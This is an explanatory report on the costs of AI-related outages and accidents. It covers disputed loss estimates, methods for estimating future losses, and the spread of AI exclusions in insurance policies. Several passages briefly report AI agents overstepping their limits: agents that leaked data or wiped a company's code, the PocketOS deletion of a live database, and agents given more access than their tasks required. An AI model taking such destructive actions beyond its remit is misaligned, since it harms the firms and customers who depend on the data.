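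Steinhauer's reply is therefore convincing for a small share of flaws, but it is a weak defence of installing every patch immediately. Nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws belong to that share. The 1.4 per cent figure also reflects quick patching by many firms, and it could rise if they slowed down or if AI made attacks cheaper.

His forecast of a peak is harder to assess. Software that people have already searched thoroughly should contain fewer undiscovered flaws. But better models may find flaws that current ones miss, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode expects the race to continue "as we get more advanced models".

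### Why the loss estimates differ so much

Anderson Economic Group, a Michigan firm that specialises in the cost of strikes and other business disruptions, produced the largest estimates. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* reports US losses of more than $6 billion from the November outages. CFi.CN's *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (2026) summarises the same analysis in Chinese and gives a breakdown.

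The insurance industry's estimates for Microsoft's outage are far lower. They come from CyberCube and Kovrr, which model computer risks, and from the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS. Cyberwrite has also calculated an upper limit.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Anderson | $7 billion | Economic loss worldwide from Microsoft's outage |
| Anderson | $6.1 billion | US economic loss from Microsoft's outage and the FAA stop |
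| CyberCube | Under $100 million, at most $350 million | Insured loss worldwide from Microsoft's outage |
| Morningstar DBRS | $300 million to $500 million | Same |
| Kovrr | $700 million (range $300 million to $1.4 billion) | Same |
| Cyberwrite | $740 million to $850 million | Insured loss if all sampled users of Exchange Online had stopped work |

(Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, credits the $700 million to Acrisure, a broker, whereas Cyberwrite's compilation credits Kovrr.)

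The $7 billion figure is a better comparison for the insurers' figures than the $6 billion that people often use, which covers one country and two events. On the $7 billion figure, insurers would pay about 1 to 10 per cent of the economic loss.

#### Anderson's figures

Anderson estimated that Microsoft's outage affected about 420 million people. A loss of $7 billion is therefore about $17 each, or 20 minutes of work at $50 an hour, which seems modest for a day without e-mail. The total depends heavily on how much time each person lost. At the same rate, five minutes each would cost $1.75 billion, and an hour would cost $21 billion.

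The figure also appeared just one day after most service returned. Life.ru's *Ущерб от глобального сбоя Microsoft оценили более чем в $7 млрд* (2026), a Russian news item that cites the German newspaper Bild, reported it on 14 November. No firm could have collected many records of lost sales by then, so the estimate must depend heavily on assumptions about what people could not do during the outage.

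Anderson estimated that the FAA stop cost $1.9 billion, which leaves $4.2 billion as the US share of the cost of Microsoft's outage. According to IATA's *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026), FAA-related delays cost airlines and passengers $10.9 billion between 2015 and 2025, or about $1 billion a year. By Anderson's estimate, one stop of several hours would have cost nearly as much as two ordinary years of delays.

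The other figure dates from the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 airports. Airlines for America's *News Updates* put the cost of a 10 per cent cut at $285 million to $580 million a day, depending on how many passengers could rebook. At that rate, $1.9 billion would be the cost of losing between a third and two-thirds of a day's flights. The true cost of a nationwide stop may rise faster than that, because there are few other flights to rebook on, but many of the flights were delayed rather than cancelled. Anderson's figure looks high but not absurd.

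CBS News also reports Anderson's finding that November was the second-costliest month of the century. That ranking must cover only a narrower class of disruption, because Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage in August 2005.

#### From economic loss to insured loss

Cyberwrite lists five things that determine how much of the loss from a shared outage insurers pay: the number of customers affected, the event that triggers the policy, the waiting period, the income a customer can prove it lost, and the policy's limits and retentions. A retention is the part of a loss the customer bears before the insurer pays.

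Many firms cannot recover their losses from an outage because their insurance does not cover its cause. Joshua Gold, a lawyer, said in *Why Microsoft Outage Will Test Cyber Insurance Policies* (Daly, 2026) that some policies cover a disruption whatever its cause, others cover only attacks, and both kinds are common. The policy must also cover failures at an outside supplier.

A waiting period works like a retention measured in time, often 8 or 12 hours. Its effect depends on the length of the outage, which was just under 24 hours by Microsoft's dates. Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* gives CyberCube's figures of about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in total. After an 8-hour wait, a customer could claim for about 10, 16 or 30 hours, depending on which duration the insurer accepts.

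Proving lost income is harder still, because most firms kept trading. Suppose a freight broker normally earns $1,000 an hour, around the clock, from bookings that arrive by e-mail. Its insurance policy has an 8-hour waiting period and a $2,500 retention.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Income that normally arrives by e-mail | $24,000 |
| Customers who telephoned instead | −$12,000 |
| Customers who booked the next day | −$6,000 |
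| **Income the broker lost** | **$6,000** |
| Part lost during the waiting period | −$2,000 |
| Retention | −$2,500 |
| **Insurance payment** | **$1,500** |

An estimate that treated every booking as lost would be sixteen times the insurance payment. Even the $6,000 may overstate the loss to society, since some of the missing customers probably went to another broker.

CyberCube's estimate comes from its catastrophe model and a database of insured firms. It is low mainly because e-mail is "not in the critical transaction path of most businesses". Reports of the outage described inconvenience and lost productivity but hardly mentioned lost revenue. Nir Perry, Cyberwrite's chief executive, lists exceptions such as freight brokers with same-day bookings, distributors who receive orders by e-mail, and law or finance firms with a filing deadline. He expects the share of customers affected to explain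 most of the difference between the low and high estimates.

Cyberwrite's own calculation used a worst case in which every company in its sample that used Exchange Online was completely idle for 24 hours. This produced a loss of $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion. After Cyberwrite applied typical policy terms and the share of firms with insurance, the insured loss was only about a tenth of that. The total loss is close to Anderson's $7 billion but does not confirm it, because it covers only about 25,000 companies and assumes that each hour without e-mail meant an hour without income. Firms with revenue of $1 billion or more made up 4 per cent of these companies but more than 70 per cent of the loss, so the total depends more on how well large companies can work around an outage than on how well small ones can.

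#### Work that people made up later

According to Daly, insurers commonly argue that customers eventually recovered their lost business. Insurers have an interest in saying so, but economists also take such recoveries into account. Kevin Sylwester, an economist quoted in SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026), expected little overall effect if activity rebounded the next day, and doubted that anyone would see "a blip" in the economic data six months later.

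That is probably right about the data, but delays still harm people. An accountant who answers Thursday's e-mail on Saturday loses part of a weekend, and a patient whose operation is postponed by two weeks spends longer in pain. Neither loss would appear in national output, and insurers would pay for neither. The economic loss is therefore likely to be well above the insured loss, even if it is well below $7 billion.

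The longer an outage lasts, the less of the lost work people can probably make up later. A one-hour outage delays a few replies, while a day-long one makes people miss deadlines. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, told Daly that claims from this unusually long outage would help show whether ten hours cost more than, less than or exactly ten times as much as one.

*We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Microsoft's own costs at up to nearly $500 million, while Life.ru mentions possible demands for $830 million in subscription refunds. Refunds and service credits are transfers, so they add nothing to the total loss.

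### The comparison with CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, disrupting airlines and hospitals. AI did not cause the outage, and the update did not follow a surge in AI-found flaws. The fact that an outage followed an update is therefore weak evidence that AI was involved.

Techeconomy reported at the time that Patrick Anderson, who heads Anderson Economic Group, put the cost of the CrowdStrike outage at $1 billion. Delta Air Lines later said that it alone had lost $500 million after cancelling 7,000 flights, according to Rogelberg (2024), in *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*. Unless Delta bore half of the world's losses, the early estimate was too low.

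Part of Delta's loss was a transfer to rival airlines that sold tickets to its stranded passengers. The passengers' wasted time, their hotel rooms and the crews' overtime were real losses.

Anderson's estimates imply that a day without e-mail cost seven times as much as an outage that grounded thousands of flights, which is hard to believe. The 2024 figure was a quick, early estimate, and the two totals may count different things. Inconvenience to hundreds of millions of office workers, for example, adds up quickly if an estimate includes it. Lost flights are easier to document than lost office work and harder to make up for later. Comparing costs between years requires using the same method for every event and updating the first estimates once companies have reported their actual losses.

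### Were these AI accidents?

None of the November outages has been shown to qualify as an AI accident under a narrow definition, which requires an AI system to malfunction. If the reports from Congress are right, the AI models worked well and found real flaws, and the harm came from how people responded to those findings.

Under a broader definition such as the OECD's, which includes indirect harm from the use of AI, the bank and NSA outages would count if hurried fixes caused them. The published evidence doesn't support counting Microsoft's outage. Counting the FAA, United and Apple outages would require stronger evidence of a link to AI-found flaws than the fact that they happened in the same week and that a bad upgrade was involved.

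The broad definition can include too much. If a hospital buys a better scanner, finds more tumours and operates on more patients, it will have more surgical accidents, but few people would call them scanner accidents. The case for calling an outage an AI accident is stronger if the tool also recommended the repairs, exaggerated their urgency or hid their risks. Forlini asks what information the AI tools gave the staff who approved the patches, and nobody has answered publicly. The answer could affect whether insurers cover the damage, since some now exclude losses from AI.

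Anyone who uses the broad definition to count costs should also count the attacks that the repairs prevented. Attackers would use AI to find flaws even if banks did not, so the right comparison is with a world in which banks used the same tools but installed the repairs more carefully. The AI-related cost of November is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in that world, and it could be small if careful testing would have left more flaws unrepaired.

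Anderson's $6.1 billion figure does not measure that cost. It covers the Microsoft outage, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the total, and the FAA stop. It leaves out the bank and NSA outages, which have the strongest reported connection to AI.

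## Estimating losses that have not happened yet

Insurers that want to cover AI agents, and regulators that want to restrict them, need estimates of losses from accidents that have not happened yet. There are few good records of past losses on which to base these estimates. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) says the total cost of AI incidents is unknown because nobody tracks and measures them consistently. According to EconoFact, insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data for predicting them. The other methods in use rely on assumptions instead of records, and a single assumption can change the estimate tenfold.

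### Incident databases as a source of costs

The AI Incident Database collects reports that people submit, and its editors group those about the same event. Both the database and the OECD's news-based monitor count events rather than dollars. Neither can be used to calculate a failure rate, because missing cases make the count too low, repeated reports make it too high, and usually only the companies involved know how often people use a system.

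Comparing two databases can give a rough idea of how many accidents are missing from both. Suppose one lists 200 accidents and the other 300, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 30 per cent of the accidents in the first. If its 300 accidents are also 30 per cent of all accidents, the total is about 1,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and counting how many of them are in the next catch. But the method assumes that an accident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Both databases depend heavily on publicity, so they tend to list the same famous accidents and miss those that were kept private. The true total is therefore probably well above 1,000.

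Publicity also distorts estimates of the average loss, because large accidents are more likely to be recorded. Suppose that in one year 1,000 accidents cost $10,000 each and ten cost $5 million each, and that a database records 1 per cent of the small ones and 80 per cent of the large ones. The average loss in the database would be about $2.2 million, while the true average would be about $59,000.

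| | All accidents | Accidents in the database |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 1,010 | 18 |
| Average loss | $59,000 | $2.2 million |
| Total loss | $60 million | $40 million |

The database omits 98 per cent of the accidents but only a third of the losses. Its total is a usable lower limit, provided the cost of each recorded accident is known. Multiplying the database's average loss by a more complete count of accidents, perhaps from a survey of firms, would be the serious mistake. The result would be $2.25 billion, more than 37 times the true figure.

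### Borrowed costs and break-even calculations

*Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), by RAND researchers Jackson and Frelinger, estimates possible losses from AI incidents by analogy with other fields. Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that they drew on cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and estimated that plausible AI incidents could cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. According to a summary on RAND's topic page *September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, the aim was to work out what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

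This reverses the usual calculation. Nobody has to say how likely an accident is, only whether it is more likely than a break-even value:

*break-even accidents per year = yearly cost of the measure ÷ (loss per accident × share of accidents prevented)*

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage can serve as the analogy. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide, far above Anderson Economic Group's early figure of $1 billion. Suppose AI suppliers could avoid some outages of this size by releasing every model update to a few customers first, at a cost of $200 million a year. The table gives the longest average gap between outages at which this would still pay for itself.

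| Loss per outage | If it prevents half of them | If it prevents one in ten |
|---|---:|---:|
| $13 billion | 32.5 years | 6.5 years |
| $5 billion | 12.5 years | 2.5 years |
| $1 billion | 2.5 years | 6 months |

The method's main attraction is that people who disagree about how often an outage will happen can still agree to pay for a measure against it. If the outage would cost $13 billion and the measure prevents half of such outages, someone who expects one every five years and someone who expects one every twenty would both pay. If the measure prevents only one in ten, only the first would, and at $1 billion neither would.

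Much of the result therefore depends on the analogy, and analysts can choose one that suits their view of regulation, such as a hurricane if they favour it or a deleted database if they oppose it. The CrowdStrike outage is a reasonable model for the damage a faulty update can do, but it did not involve AI, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI will cause an outage. The $13 billion may also include transfers, which a government should leave out. The $200 million also needs checking, because releasing updates slowly delays the useful ones too.

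### Jackson's argument about middling accidents

Jackson's 2026 paper is about the combined cost of many AI accidents, none of them a national disaster. It builds on Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Firms are adding AI agents, which act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, to systems that are already complex and tightly coupled. Jackson infers that people should assume there will be "normal AI accidents" that prevention cannot eliminate. Each may be affordable, but together they could cancel out much or even all of what AI contributes. Jackson therefore argues that a country or firm should aim for the largest benefit after these costs rather than race to be first.

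Jackson argues that the accidents have begun, citing news reports of agents that leaked data or wiped a company's code. The paper also cites a Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Jackson uses "normal" more loosely than Perrow, who did not apply it to avoidable accidents. Jackson suggests that the surprise in AI accidents may come less from two faults combining than from a system acting on seemingly clear instructions and producing an unexpected result. Many such accidents are avoidable by Perrow's standard, as the PocketOS deletion was. Their number depends on what firms do, so no one can calculate it from a theory of complex systems.

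The paper describes four possible futures but gives no amounts for them, so the dollar figures here are invented. The last column shows a rival with costs 5 per cent lower, the advantage Jackson uses in an illustration.

| Scenario | Accidents | Cost per $100 of benefit | Net result | Net result for the rival |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Significant net benefit | Mostly small and local | $10 | $90 | $90.50 |
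| 2. Small net benefit | More frequent or larger | $95 | $5 | $9.75 |
| 3. Small net cost | Frequent, large and spreading between sectors | $102 | −$2 | $3.10 |
| 4. Significant net cost | Nearly catastrophic | $200 | −$100 | −$90 |

In Jackson's illustration of the second and third scenarios, one country or firm gets advanced AI first, and its rival gets it later but handles accidents slightly better. With the table's figures for scenario 2, a rival that starts five years late catches up about ten years after the leader began. In scenario 3, the leader loses money every year while the rival makes a small profit.

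These results depend on costs being almost as large as benefits, because a 5 per cent saving would otherwise not make a big difference to the net benefit. In scenario 1 the same rival would need about 900 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that managing risk matters less in the milder scenarios, and labels the graphs as notional.

The paper assumes most of what a forecaster would want to know. All four scenarios assume large benefits and differ only in the type and size of the harm. The illustration also holds costs constant, although they might fall as firms learn from their accidents or rise as firms give agents more dangerous work. The harm includes crime, deliberate misuse and unrest over lost jobs as well as accidents, so even if measurements matched scenario 3, they would not show that accidents alone had cancelled AI's benefits.

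Jackson considers the first scenario the likely best case, because the incidents so far have been fairly cheap and have mostly hurt those who caused them. The second reason is doubtful, because PocketOS's customers and the families in the Dutch benefits scandal had no say in the systems that harmed them.

By a rough calculation, the other scenarios are far away. If AI adds $500 billion a year to the world's output (another invented figure), a $13 billion outage would have to happen every nine or ten days to cancel the gain. Accidents costing $60,000 each would have to happen more than eight million times a year. At one accident per 100,000 agent runs, that would take over 800 billion runs, or two or three a day for each of a billion users. That many runs is conceivable, but most of them would not have access to anything worth $60,000. Jackson's argument is a good reason to track total losses,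 but it gives little reason to expect them to reach any particular level.

### Invented scenarios and real underwriters

Some accidents have no good analogy, and someone has to imagine them before anyone can estimate their cost. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group invent detailed AI disasters and another group estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The second group would be insurance underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price. The paper is about catastrophes, but the procedure would work equally well for smaller accidents, such as a failed booking system.

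Its model is an exercise that the US government runs for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares insurers' most extreme terrorism losses. In the programme's yearly "data call", the Treasury describes an attack that has never happened, and insurers calculate what it would cost them and the government (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). Since 2017 all but the smallest insurers in this market have had to take part.

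The scenarios are very specific. One describes a car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. It includes the wind speed and the area over which the dust spreads. This detail lets an insurer look up which buildings and workers it covers in the area, instead of guessing what "a terrorist attack" might cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

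The total loss in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has studied disaster scenarios for decades, but Carpenter and colleagues note that 57 underwriting firms took part in its 2023 exercises, compared with an estimated 700 or more companies in the 2017 American data call.

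For AI, *Dark Speculation* proposes a repeating cycle:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario.
2. Underwriters estimate its yearly probability and the loss if it happens.
3. They also update their estimates for accidents that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and writes another.

The paper sorts possible events into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those nobody has thought of yet. Each round moves at least one event out of the last group. The combined estimate is the expected yearly loss from the first two groups.

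Suppose, for example, that hospitals have had four AI accidents a year, costing an average of $5 million each, or $20 million a year. A scenario then describes the failure of a scheduling model that most of them share. Underwriters put its probability at 2 per cent a year and its cost at $2 billion, which adds $40 million and brings the total to $60 million. An analyst who looks only at history would stop at $20 million. One who has vaguely considered a shared failure, and gives it a quarter of the weight it deserves, would arrive at $30 million. In the paper's notation, that analyst falls short by

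*(1 − π) × λ × ξ*

where π is the weight (here 0.25), λ the yearly frequency (0.02) and ξ the average loss ($2 billion). The shortfall is $30 million.

The formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' figure, not the true expected loss, so it does not show that inventing scenarios improves the estimate. If the real probability is 0.2 per cent, the scenario should add only $4 million, for a correct total of $24 million. The analyst who ignored the scenario is then much closer to the correct total than the underwriters are.

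Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses can't be checked against real ones. They assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which would make the estimate less precise but not biased. That assumption could easily be wrong, because underwriters read the same news and may use the same software, so they could err in the same direction. Moody's is already developing a commercial tool that assigns losses for the terrorism exercise.

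The terrorism exercise mainly requires estimates of losses, which underwriters are good at making, but an AI version would also need probabilities. A week without a cloud provider costs a hospital about the same whether a terrorist, a power cut or an AI agent caused it, and Carpenter and colleagues rely on this similarity when they argue that the method would transfer to AI. But knowing what an outage costs does not help predict how often an agent will cause one. The loss estimates would therefore deserve much more trust than the probabilities, and an agency could publish the two separately. A firm could then use the loss estimates in a break-even calculation and decide for itself whether the accident was likely enough to matter.

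The mathematics also assumes that disasters occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues concede in the 2026 essay that one AI failure might make others more likely. In that case, adding up separate scenarios would understate losses in the worst years.

Carpenter and colleagues expect a yearly list of imagined AI disasters to reduce alarm, because a scenario that sounds frightening in outline may require a long chain of unlikely events when every step is written down. They also want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster do not decide how probable it is. This should help, though an insurer that sells cover against AI accidents has some interest in a high estimate.

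Writing scenarios would probably be useful even if nobody believed the loss estimates, because a good scenario shows where a different action would have prevented the loss. If PocketOS had written a one-page scenario in which an agent deleted its live database, somebody would have had to ask where the backups were stored.

### Pricing one task at a time

An insurer that covers thousands of ordinary agent runs needs a way to price them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single price can suit an AI model, because the same command may be harmless on a test copy and ruinous in a bank. The paper proposes trace-economic underwriting, which prices each task from the agent's recorded actions (the trace), the customer's exposed assets and the terms of the insurance.

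Fixed rules first sort the actions into types such as reading, writing, deleting and making payments. Each action then gets a score based on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the situation is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly any damage could be traced to it. Difficulty of undoing multiplies all the rest, so an agent that only reads files scores zero. The score for the whole task gives extra weight to the riskiest actions. A further set of rules turns that score and the customer's details into a probability and a size of loss, and then into an expected claim:

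*expected claim = chance of loss × attribution × (1 − customer's share) × average insured amount*

Attribution is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how clearly the agent's actions caused the loss. The insured amount is the part of the loss above the deductible, up to the policy's limit.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying booking records worth $60,000. The attribution factor is 0.8 and the customer bears 10 per cent. The policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $40,000 limit. The insurer would pay on $40,000 of the loss, so the expected claim is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $40,000, or $28.80. The expected economic loss is $60, about twice as much. If the agent works instead on a test copy worth $5,000, the expected claim is zero because any loss would be below the deductible.

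The same figures can be used to decide when a person should check the agent's work. A $10 check that would prevent 80 per cent of the loss saves about $23 in expected claims on the live records, so it is worth doing. On a task with an expected claim of $5, it would save only $4.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. A single price for every user of the same agent differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing each task separately reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. In another simulation, the overcharged customers left, which raised the price for those who remained.

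The team also used records of 1,000 real coding tasks. It set the prices using three types of customer and tested them on the fourth. The average error fell from $4,067 to $271 for coding firms, but only from $6,080 to $1,890 for financial firms, which had just 41 examples. Checking the tasks that the method picked out reduced the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses by 72 per cent. A panel of AI reviewers gave the same protection, but with checks on 51 per cent of tasks instead of 19 per cent.

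These results are weaker than they look because no insurer paid any of the claims. The agents' actions in the coding records were real, but the customers' losses came from the rules, and the same kind of rules set the prices. The $569 error therefore mainly shows that the method can reproduce its own assumptions. The 72 per cent reduction also depends on an assumption about how much loss a check prevents.

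Xu and colleagues also ran a more independent test of how well their score identified danger, using 5,000 coding runs, and the result was modest. Given one bad run and one good one, the score would rank the bad one as riskier about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions would do so 68 per cent of the time. The researchers prefer their own score because customers and claims staff can inspect it, which is a fair reason given that people dispute claims.

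Experts reviewed 300 of the rules' results and accepted 295 without change. Xu and colleagues say that this supports the rules but not the size of the losses, which they based on 31 public cases. They present the findings as evidence about which pricing policy works better, not as rates an insurer could charge. Their caution seems right, because an overcharge of $17,000 for one task is more than most firms would pay a person to do the work. The simulated tasks must be unusually dangerous or their losses too high.

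The method also works only for an agent with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. Without those limits, an insurer has no comparable records to use in setting a price. Many of the accidents in 2025 and 2026 happened because an agent had more access than its task required.

Pricing each task accurately would not protect an insurer from a flaw that all its customers share. Suppose a task's expected claim is $30, but in 1 per cent of years a faulty model update raises it to $3,000 for every customer. The long-run average is then about $60. If tasks failed independently, adding customers would bring each year's average closer to that figure. With the shared flaw, the standard deviation of the yearly average (its typical distance from $60) stays near $296 however many customers the insurer has. Xu and colleagues conclude that such failures need separate limits or outside financial support.

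### A simulated year

To get from single accidents to a yearly total, insurers usually model how often accidents happen separately from how much each one costs. Carpenter and colleagues start from the simplest version:

*yearly loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N*

N is the number of accidents in the year and each Z is the cost of one of them. Both vary at random. If they are independent, the average yearly loss is the average number of accidents multiplied by the average cost.

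Suppose an industry has an average of 20 AI accidents a year that cost at least $100,000. A common way to describe heavy-tailed losses above such a minimum is a power law:

*chance that a loss exceeds x = (100,000 ÷ x)^α*

α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 2, one accident in 100 causes a loss at least ten times the minimum, and if α is 1.2, about one in 16 does.

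A computer can simulate a year by first drawing the number of accidents, say 18. For each accident it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and sets the loss to $100,000 × U^(−1/α). An ordinary draw of 0.5 gives a loss of $141,000 if α is 2 and $178,000 if α is 1.2, which is hardly a difference. A rare draw of 0.001 gives $3.2 million in the first case and $31.6 million in the second. After many thousands of simulated years, the averages settle near these values:

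| α | Median loss | Average loss | Average year | A loss above $10 million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 | $141,000 | $200,000 | $4 million | Once in 500 years |
| 1.5 | $159,000 | $300,000 | $6 million | Once in 50 years |
| 1.2 | $178,000 | $600,000 | $12 million | Once in 13 years |
| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1.1 million | $22 million | Once in 8 years |

Every row has the same number of accidents, and the typical accident costs nearly the same, but the average annual loss ranges from $4 million to $22 million. If α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average.

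Losses from a real accident are finite, so a careful analyst sets a maximum loss per accident. With α at 1.2, a cap of $1 billion lowers the average annual loss from $12 million to $10.4 million, and a cap of $100 million lowers it to $9.5 million. The cap matters less than α here, but more as α approaches 1.

Past losses can be a misleading guide to long-run cost for many years. With α at 1.2 and no cap, accidents costing more than $10 million account for 40 per cent of the long-run cost, but about 92 per cent of years have none. Total losses in those years average $7.2 million. The industry has a 45 per cent chance of going a decade without a loss above $10 million, and its managers could then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the full cost was $7 million a year.

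More data would help, up to a point. A hundred accurately measured losses, or about five years' worth, would normally be enough to tell an α of 2 from one of 1.2. They would not reliably distinguish 1.2 from 1.1, even though the average year is almost twice as expensive at 1.1.

AI accidents have far fewer usable figures than that. If somebody fitted the power law to 31 losses, the number of public cases that Xu and colleagues used, and got an α of 1.2, the typical error would be about 0.2 in either direction. With a cap of $1 billion, the average yearly loss would then range from about $7 million to $20 million. That range allows only for chance, not for the possibility that the 31 cases became public because they were unusually expensive, or that the power law stops fitting above the largest loss so far. An estimate for the industry should therefore give the range and the values of α behind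 it, because a single figure such as $12 million would hide the most important assumption.

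## Insurance: who pays and what incentives it creates

An insurer that cannot tell whether an average year will cost $7 million or $20 million can charge for the higher figure or refuse the risk. It may also cover the risk without realizing it, as most insurers did with AI until 2026.

### Which policy pays for an AI loss

Businesses buy separate policies for different kinds of loss. General liability insurance pays when a firm injures people or damages their property. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays when a client loses money because of the firm's faulty work. Cyber insurance covers lost data, hacking and computer outages.

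An AI accident can fall under any of several types of insurance. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026), a law firm's advice to policyholders, assigns a driverless car crash to general or product liability insurance, and a failed logistics platform to cyber or property insurance. After a data deletion like the one at PocketOS, the software company would normally claim on a cyber policy for the cost of rebuilding its own records, and on a professional liability policy if a rental firm sued it.

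Few such policies mention AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), lawyers use the term "silent AI" when an insurer covers a loss because nothing in the policy excludes it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Insurers have not charged customers for silent cover and may contest their claims.

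Experts disagree about how far existing insurance covers AI losses. Jones Day expects many traditional policies to cover them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re finds that these policies often don't address false outputs, discriminatory models and models that lose accuracy over time (Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, charts 14 AI risks against eight types of insurance policy. It marks cover as available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in 9 and excluded in 90. The number of exclusions overstates the gap in cover, because each type of policy is meant for only some risks. Fire insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover patent lawsuits. If exactly one policy fully covered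 each risk, the chart would still show 98 exclusions. It is more worrying that some AI risks aren't covered by any of the eight types.

### The wording of the exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) prints in full. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. The other two remove parts of the same coverage. ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data that can create content or responses.

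The words "arising out of" make the exclusion broad. An insurance researcher explains in Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, that a builder who used AI for only one estimate on a job could lose cover if that estimate contributed to a later claim. Policyholders have a defence, however, because courts traditionally read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of cover.

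Verisk's Joseph Lam told The Insurer (2025) that the exclusions target generative AI because customers thought it posed unique risks, whereas businesses had used other AI for decades. But the definition may also cover some of that other AI. For example, a program that predicts house prices is also trained on data, and an insurer could argue that a predicted price is a "response".

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion, which bars claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. This includes claims over promises made by a chatbot or a firm's failure to notice that others' content came from AI. The exclusion's definition of AI closely resembles the OECD's, so it would clearly include Zillow's pricing model.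 The exclusion could even apply to an outage in which no AI malfunctioned. If a client sued a bank over payments delayed by a hurried patch, the insurer could argue that the claim arose from the AI model that found the flaw.

ISO's exclusions matter less for deleted databases, because general liability insurers had already removed much of their cover for digital losses in response to cyber risk. Those losses now fall mainly under cyber and professional policies. Maschke, Nelson and Simek say in *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* that cyber policies are not yet the main problem. That may change, since CSIS reports that in July 2026 ISO was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

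### How many policies have them?

By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from coverage, according to The Information. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

An approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state filing records up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. Rosanes (2026) is headlined *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but the thousands are filing records, not policies. An insurer that files two forms in 40 states creates 80 records, so about 50 such insurers could account for the whole count. The number of policies with an exclusion could be far higher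 than the number of records, or close to zero.

AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. In July, Lam, who helped write ISO's forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the article, expects insurers to adopt some version of the exclusions quickly, but notes that a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI.

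Lam defends exclusions, arguing that without them an insurer might refuse the customer altogether. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Both can be right, because a firm can tell from a narrow exclusion which cover it still needs to buy, but under Berkley's wording it has to guess about almost every claim.

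### Policies written for AI

A small market now sells the cover that others are removing. CSIS describes several products:

| Insurer | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
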